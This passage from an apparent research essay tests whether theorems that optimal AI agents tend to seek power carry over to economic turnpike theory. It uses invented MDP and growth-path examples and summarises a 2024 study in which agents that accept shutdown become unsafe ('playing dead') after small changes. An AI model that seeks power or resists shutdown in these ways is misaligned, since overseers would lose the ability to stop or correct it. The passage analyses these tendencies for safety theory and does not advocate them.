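This is weaker than the conjecture, because nothing limits how many reward functions favour a′ by a smaller margin. An invented example shows that such reward functions can reverse the majority. Suppose the five-state MDP also has a pit that the agent can never leave, and each move from the junction has a 1% chance of ending there. Staying at the dead end now has two near copies, with ε = 0.02. Suppose the six rewards are −1, −1,000, −1,000,000 and so on. If moves never ended in the pit, right would be better in 480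 of the 720 ways to assign these rewards to the states. With the 1% chance, right is better in only 300 and left in 420, because even a small chance of the pit matters when its reward is so much worse than the dead end's.

For many other reward functions, the 1% makes little difference. With six evenly spaced rewards, right is still better in all 480 arrangements where it was better without the 1%. With independent uniform draws, the probability that right is better falls only from 0.667 to 0.665. The conjecture fails because "most" has to hold in every orbit, including those with extreme rewards. It does hold for orbits in which no reward function makes a′ better by a positive amount of ε × span(r) or less. A similar gap condition is needed to extend the average-reward theorem to a discounted agent.

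The framework of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* has the same problem, because swapping rewards between near copies may fail to reverse close decisions. We could exclude the parameters that produce close decisions in favour of a′. The theorem would then apply, but only because we had removed its possible exceptions.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) examines whether an agent that does not resist shutdown still accepts it after a small change to its MDP. When the reward function is known and the policy is near-optimal, the agent still accepts shutdown after changes that are small in the bisimulation metric, which compares states by their rewards and by where actions lead. In another case, which the paper calls "playing dead", arbitrarily small changes can make a safe agent unsafe. These results concern the stability of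 one agent's behaviour, so they do not provide the missing bound on close decisions across an orbit.

### Counting over tied growth paths

Turnpike theorems don't determine which of several equally fast growth paths a planner will choose. An orbit count might, if planners differ only in which goods they value. In the earlier two-sector example, the sectors tied when both doubled the crop each period, and the planner chose the sector with two possible final goods under four of the six targets.

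To generalise this, let X and Y be two growth paths with the same growth factor α. For each path, we divide the final stocks a planner can obtain by following it for T periods by αᵀ. Suppose that swapping some goods in pairs turns every scaled stock from X into one available from Y. The matching argument then applies with goods in place of states, so Y is better than X for at least as many targets in each orbit as X is better than Y. Exchanging goods in a target keeps it inside Radner's class, unlike exchanging the values of whole final stocks.

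The growth factors have to be exactly equal. Any lasting difference eventually outweighs a fixed set of weights on goods, as the two-sector example with a 5% advantage showed. A proof would also need the following:

- A barrier between the paths. If the planner can move freely from X to Y late in the plan, the early choice commits it to nothing, and the count does not predict that choice.
- A comparison that covers the end of the plan. Turnpike theorems allow a limited number of periods off the path, and what the planner does in them affects which final stocks are available. The swap must match those stocks too, for every sufficiently long plan.
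- A way to handle fixed differences in output, which neither disappear nor grow as the plan lengthens.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet outside symmetrical examples. Suppose both sectors double the crop each period, but turning Y's crop into its final goods wastes a fifth of it. If the weights on the three goods are 3, 2 and 1 in some order, Y is still better for four of the six targets. If they are 11, 10 and 9, X is better for all six, however long the plan lasts. Y is better for most targets only if the gap between the weights is large enough, just as a near copy requires a large enough gap between the rewards.

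The matching argument already gives a theorem when the paths are exactly symmetrical and the choice between them is permanent. A useful extension to ordinary economies would need a bound on close decisions and a reason to weight the permuted targets equally.

| Item | Origin | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat technologies | Capital theory | Carry over to MDP turnpike theorems, but not to the power-seeking count | Zero-loss alternatives remove the limit on time off a particular path, but in an orbit they only create ties |
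| Increasing returns | Capital theory | Do not affect theorems stated from a given state | The long-run destination depends on the start, which these theorems hold fixed |
| Arbitrary optimal dynamics | Capital theory | Break claims about every target, but not claims about most | One exception refutes "every", while "most" requires a count |
| POWER detour | Power-seeking theory | Carries over as a limit on what support prices measure | A higher average value need not benefit more planners |
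| Irregular randomness | Power-seeking theory | Does not carry over when losses are strict | Small changes destroy exact symmetries but leave strict losses in place |
| Value losses as a tolerance for near copies | Capital theory | Partly works | The larger option set is nearly optimal for at least half of each orbit, but close decisions can reverse the strict majority |
| Orbit counts over tied growth paths | Power-seeking theory | Work under exact symmetry and are otherwise open | Unequal growth eventually overrides the count, and fixed differences in output can reverse it |
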